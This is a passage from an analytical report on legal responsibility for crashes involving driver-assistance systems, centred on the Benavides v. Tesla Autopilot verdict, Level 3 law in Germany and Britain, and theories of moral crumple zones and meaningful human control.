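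That conclusion applies to emergency braking and to early Level 2 systems. It doesn't extend to Guardian, which was supposed to steer and accelerate as well, or to the current version of FSD. Several other comparisons are tempting but don't work:

| Comparison | Why the data don't allow it |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking's 49 percent against Tesla's 85 percent | The first figure covers only crashes into the vehicle ahead, and the second has a mismatched baseline |
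| FSD against a person driving the same Tesla | Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla doesn't publish enough detail to correct for this |
| FSD against other carmakers' Level 2 systems | The reporting order includes no mileage, and some companies detect more of their crashes than others |
| FSD in the Netherlands against FSD in the United States | The software and monitoring differ, and the Dutch distance is still short |
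| A supervised system against an emergency system alone | Cars with a supervised system normally have emergency braking too, so their record reflects both |

The first comparison is probably the most misleading, because the 49 percent reduction applies only to rear-end crashes. If those make up 30 percent of the crashes a driver causes, emergency braking reduces her total by about 15 percent. That benefit is still much better established than the one Tesla claims.

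NHTSA now lists Tesla among the carmakers that have contributed data to PARTS, so future studies may include its cars. To separate the effect of FSD from the effect of owning a new Tesla, the analysts would need to know when and on which roads each driver had the system switched on, not just which cars have it.

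## Who is held responsible for a crash

A court may have to decide who was at fault even when the records of the last few seconds before the crash are incomplete. Under both arrangements, it starts from the premise that the person behind the wheel is the driver.

### The driver in law

Holding the driver responsible matches what happens in a car with an emergency override system but often not in one with a supervised system, though this difference matters little in law. In a Florida lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, neither side disputed that the operator of a Level 2 car is in control of it and must obey all traffic laws, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George and colleagues see a tension in drivers remaining legally responsible while doing less to control the car.

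After a crash, a prosecutor can charge the driver with a crime, and a victim can sue her for careless driving. The victim can also sue the carmaker for selling a defective product or failing to warn of its dangers. These claims don't exclude one another, so proving that the driver was careless doesn't clear the carmaker.

In his 2016 talk, Pratt predicted that liability under a guardian system would be "mostly with the driver" and only occasionally with the manufacturer. He said a company that builds a chauffeur system is "100 percent liable", but he meant a system that drives all the time without supervision. Neither prediction fits a supervised system, which does most of the driving even though the law treats the person much like a driver who has only a guardian.

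### What changes at Level 3

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 to allow Level 3 automation. While the system is driving, the person may turn her attention away from the traffic. She must stay ready to take over without delay, on request or when it is obvious that the system can't cope. If the car hits something before either happens, she has probably done nothing wrong.

Under German law, the keeper of a car is liable for the harm it causes, whether a person or the automated system was driving, so the keeper's insurer normally pays the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the carmaker, but it has to prove that the car was defective.

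Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. A company is responsible to the regulator for the driving instead. She loses this protection if she is asked to take over and doesn't do so within the permitted time. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in 2027. The Act covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them, so a person supervising a Level 2 system in Britain would still be the driver.

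Applying these rules requires knowing whether the system or the person had control at each moment. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore requires a Level 3 car to record when the system was on, when it signalled the person to take over, and when the person took over.

| Arrangement | What the law expects of the person | When the maker may share the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency override | To drive | The machine intervenes wrongly, or fails in a situation it should have handled |
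| Supervised system | To drive, which here means watching and correcting | The design or marketing encourages people to stop watching, or an error leaves them no time to react |
| Level 3 | To respond to a request | The machine causes a crash while she is entitled to look away |

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important test of the second row so far is the Florida lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home. The two-lane rural road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light.

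McGee had Autopilot on. It limited the car to 45 mph away from motorways, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

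McGee acknowledged that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. A car travelling at 62 mph covers that distance in about 11 seconds. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and its emergency brakes never engaged. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 m away. Stopping from that speed takes 48 m even with hard braking and no reaction time, so the alert came too late for McGee, who was looking at the floor, to stop the car before the impact.

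He had also ignored many earlier warnings. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times, each called a "strikeout". He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on that drive, and one more chime would have triggered another.

#### Why the judge let a jury decide

McGee settled with the victims separately, so Tesla was the only defendant. The company asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely and that the car wouldn't stop for signs or traffic lights. Tesla said its critics were in effect calling Autopilot defective because it didn't stop drivers from being irresponsible.

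In June 2025 Bloom dismissed two of the four claims but let a jury hear the other two, defective design and failure to warn. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Bloom wrote that a juror could conclude he saw himself as a captain, who is responsible for the voyage but trusts his first mate to step in. He could therefore have known that he was responsible without knowing what the machine couldn't do.

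Tesla also relied on its warnings. Before using Autosteer for the first time, McGee had to agree on the touchscreen to pay close attention and be prepared to override it. Bloom found that the touchscreen messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention the risk of injury or death. The owner's manual did, but McGee hadn't read it. In Florida, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate. But the plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to find on the car's screen, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

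#### The verdict and the damages

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla has to pay only its own share, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of that total, so a carmaker that looked only at the division of fault would badly underestimate what such a case can cost.

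#### Was Tesla's share fair?

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues against the verdict on behalf of business groups. The plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking a restriction on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that these features weren't standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company made it. It adds that no car of that year could have prevented the crash.

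The plaintiffs replied that General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads and used a camera to watch the driver. These features were unusual but clearly possible. The Chamber also writes that McGee "overrode every safety feature", although the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is the link between these features and the crash. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, McGee would have been steering the car himself and might still have reached for his phone. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

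The argument about lockouts is stronger, because it rests on what Tesla had recorded about this particular driver. Another expert, Alan Moore, said Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. Cummings thought the suspensions Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day. A jury could reasonably decide that a company shares the blame if its system locks a driver out 23 times and lets him back in each time.

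#### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages.

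If "net" refers to Tesla's own share, three times that amount is about $128 million, and the award would fall by $72 million. If it refers to the victims' full losses, three times that amount is about $387 million, and the award would stand. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify any punishment.

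The appeal appears to still be pending. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. Its sponsor can file it again.

One jury's verdict is a poor guide to what others would decide, and Tesla has avoided some further trials. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The family of the woman killed in Katy has sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

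### California's ruling on Tesla's marketing

A company has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, so Tesla's marketing mattered in the Benavides case. Bloom found that the name Autopilot and Elon Musk's claims about it made it debatable whether the danger of relying on the system was obvious.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, had pursued the same issue since 2022, accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that this marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing before the sales suspension began.

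Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company's licence. Tesla still went to court to have the finding overturned.

The ruling changed what Tesla told every new buyer in the largest American car market, a change the Benavides verdict did not directly require. But the ruling didn't assign blame for any crash, and a jury elsewhere doesn't have to follow it.

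Buyers who want their money back have had less success. In October 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, broke up a class action in which consumers accused Tesla of misleading them about its cars' ability to drive themselves, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Whether buyers may sue as a group is separate from whether the marketing misled them.

### A supervising driver in a criminal court

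A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company, but a criminal court decides only whether the accused is guilty.

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in a Model S as it left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was probably the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system.

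A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

Autopilot did not stop for red lights at that time, so Riad had a clear duty to brake. But he had a hand on the wheel, which satisfied Tesla's check for driver attention, much as other drivers did in the crashes that NHTSA examined. A civil jury could have considered how much that check encouraged him to stop watching the road. In the criminal case, any such encouragement could at most reduce his sentence.

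### When the guard makes the mistake

Courts have much less experience with emergency systems that injure somebody. Suppose a system swerves to avoid a hazard that isn't there and hits a car in the next lane. The driver was steering correctly, so she bears little or no fault, and the manufacturer could be liable for nearly all the harm.

The maker might reply that she could have overpowered the steering, but most people in the Michigan simulator couldn't when the guidance was stiff. A driver who has never felt the guard act can hardly be expected to do better.

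Needless braking is harder to judge because the car is usually hit from behind. Courts commonly presume that a driver who hits the car in front was following too closely. The driver behind may then pay more for the machine's mistake than the manufacturer does, particularly if nobody checks the data.

When an emergency override system fails to act, the driver has nearly always made the first mistake, and a victim has to show that a reasonable design would have caught it. In the Benavides case, Tesla argued that its emergency braking was designed only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. Cummings couldn't say whether the emergency braking had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it. The verdict is therefore of little use in predicting how a jury would treat an emergency system on its own.

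In the earlier crash-rate example, a guard that intervened needlessly once every 50,000 miles failed to prevent 2 crashes per million miles and caused 0.2. By this rough estimate, the maker would be clearly at fault in about 9 percent of these crashes, which agrees with Pratt's prediction. If the guard intervened needlessly once every 5,000 miles, the share would rise to half. Pratt's claim is therefore true only of a guard that rarely intervenes when it shouldn't.

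Liability also affects how engineers set the threshold for intervening. If a maker pays for every wrongful swerve but never for a failure to act, it has a reason to make the emergency override intervene too rarely. The override might then prevent one crash per million miles when it could have prevented three, and the people hurt in the other two would have no claim. If the maker pays for every failure as well, it has a reason to make the override intervene too often, or to leave it out. The Chamber warns of both results, noting that wider emergency braking would also mean more braking for phantom threats. Courts could reduce the problem by asking whether the threshold was reasonable across all the cars that use it, instead of considering only the crash in the case.

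### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

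One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts attributed the crash to pilot error, but Elish argues that they gave too little weight to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice and then returned control to them when flying was hardest.

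A person supervising a car is in much the same position. Because she has final authority at every moment, people can always say that she should have used it. The idea fits best where an attentive driver would have had almost no time to react, as when a car stops at a red light and then pulls away into crossing traffic.

Elish's account fits McGee less well. He had 11 seconds, had raised the speed himself, and had defeated 23 lockouts. He was careless and carried two-thirds of the blame, and it is hard to argue that he deserved much less. The account better explains why Tesla thought he should carry all of it.

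A driver with a guard is less likely to be blamed unfairly, because she controls the car nearly all the time. She could still become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the machine's error, if the guard swerved wrongly and the police found only a damaged car and a person holding the wheel. A driver can also blame the machine for his own act, as the driver in Katy may have done. A reliable record of which commands came from the driver and which from the machine would remedy both problems.

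### Meaningful human control

Elish describes how blame goes to the wrong person. The theory of meaningful human control sets out what would have to be true for it to go to the right one. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on a debate about autonomous weapons. They proposed two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
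- Tracing: it is possible to trace the system's behaviour to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to have their hands on the controls. A car could track human reasons very well while driving itself, and it could track nobody's reasons even with a person holding the wheel. George and colleagues explain that a system can respond to the driver's immediate reasons or to more distant ones, such as those of its designers or the government.

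#### A supervising person

When FSD runs a stop sign, the car fails to respond to a reason to stop that everyone on the road shares. The supervisor is there to correct this by braking, but she can do so only if she notices in time. Because human attention is limited, a design that relies on her will sometimes fail.

It is also doubtful that the car's behaviour traces to McGee. He understood that others would hold him responsible, but he believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, so he met only half of the tracing condition. Tesla's engineers knew much more about what Autopilot could do, and the company had recorded his lockouts. On this theory, the car's behaviour traces at least partly to the engineers and the company, which agrees with the jury's decision to divide the fault.

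#### A guarding machine

A guard that follows the minimal-intervention rule does well on tracking because it overrides the driver only to avoid a crash, a reason she almost certainly shares. In Katy, the car may have done the opposite, because if the driver had passed out, it obeyed a command with no reason behind it.

Responsibility for ordinary driving is easy to trace to the driver, but responsibility for an emergency intervention is harder to trace to her because she can't know the threshold at which the car will intervene. The people who chose that threshold do know it, so they are the natural ones to hold responsible for a wrongful swerve.

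The theory's main practical use is to check a system's design. If nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, the company should settle who is responsible before a crash happens. The theory is not a legal test, and it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough or how to divide responsibility between several people.

### Is it fair to hold a driver to the terms she accepted?

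Carmakers can reasonably reply that the driver chose to switch the system on, accepted the car's requirement that she pay attention, and could take over whenever she liked. She also enjoyed the convenience. In the Benavides case, nobody disputed that McGee, the driver, was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. If courts excused drivers like him, others might watch the road even less.

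This is a strong argument for holding drivers responsible for choosing to look away. An adult who has had 23 lockouts knows he is supposed to watch the road. But the argument doesn't justify holding the driver solely responsible, for three reasons.

A driver who is allowed to take over may not have time to do so usefully, for example if she has only half a second. The company's other statements can also make the terms of supervision unclear, as when a driver reads that she must watch the road and then hears the chief executive say that whether she can text depends on the traffic. With Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, she may not have agreed to supervise at all, because the car can switch FSD on by itself.

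The third reason, and the most important in law, is that Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to any terms. An agreement between a driver and a carmaker may settle what the two owe each other, but it can't reduce what either owes a bystander.

A fairer rule would hold the driver responsible for errors that an attentive person would have had time to correct, and the maker responsible for the rest. The maker would also share responsibility for correctable errors if its design or marketing predictably made drivers less attentive. Under this rule, McGee would still carry most of the blame, but a driver whose car suddenly pulled out against a red light would carry little.

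To decide who is responsible for a crash, a court has to know when the hazard became visible, what the machine detected and when the person reacted. The carmaker usually holds that information. According to Electrek, an independent researcher in the Benavides case had to recover crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.
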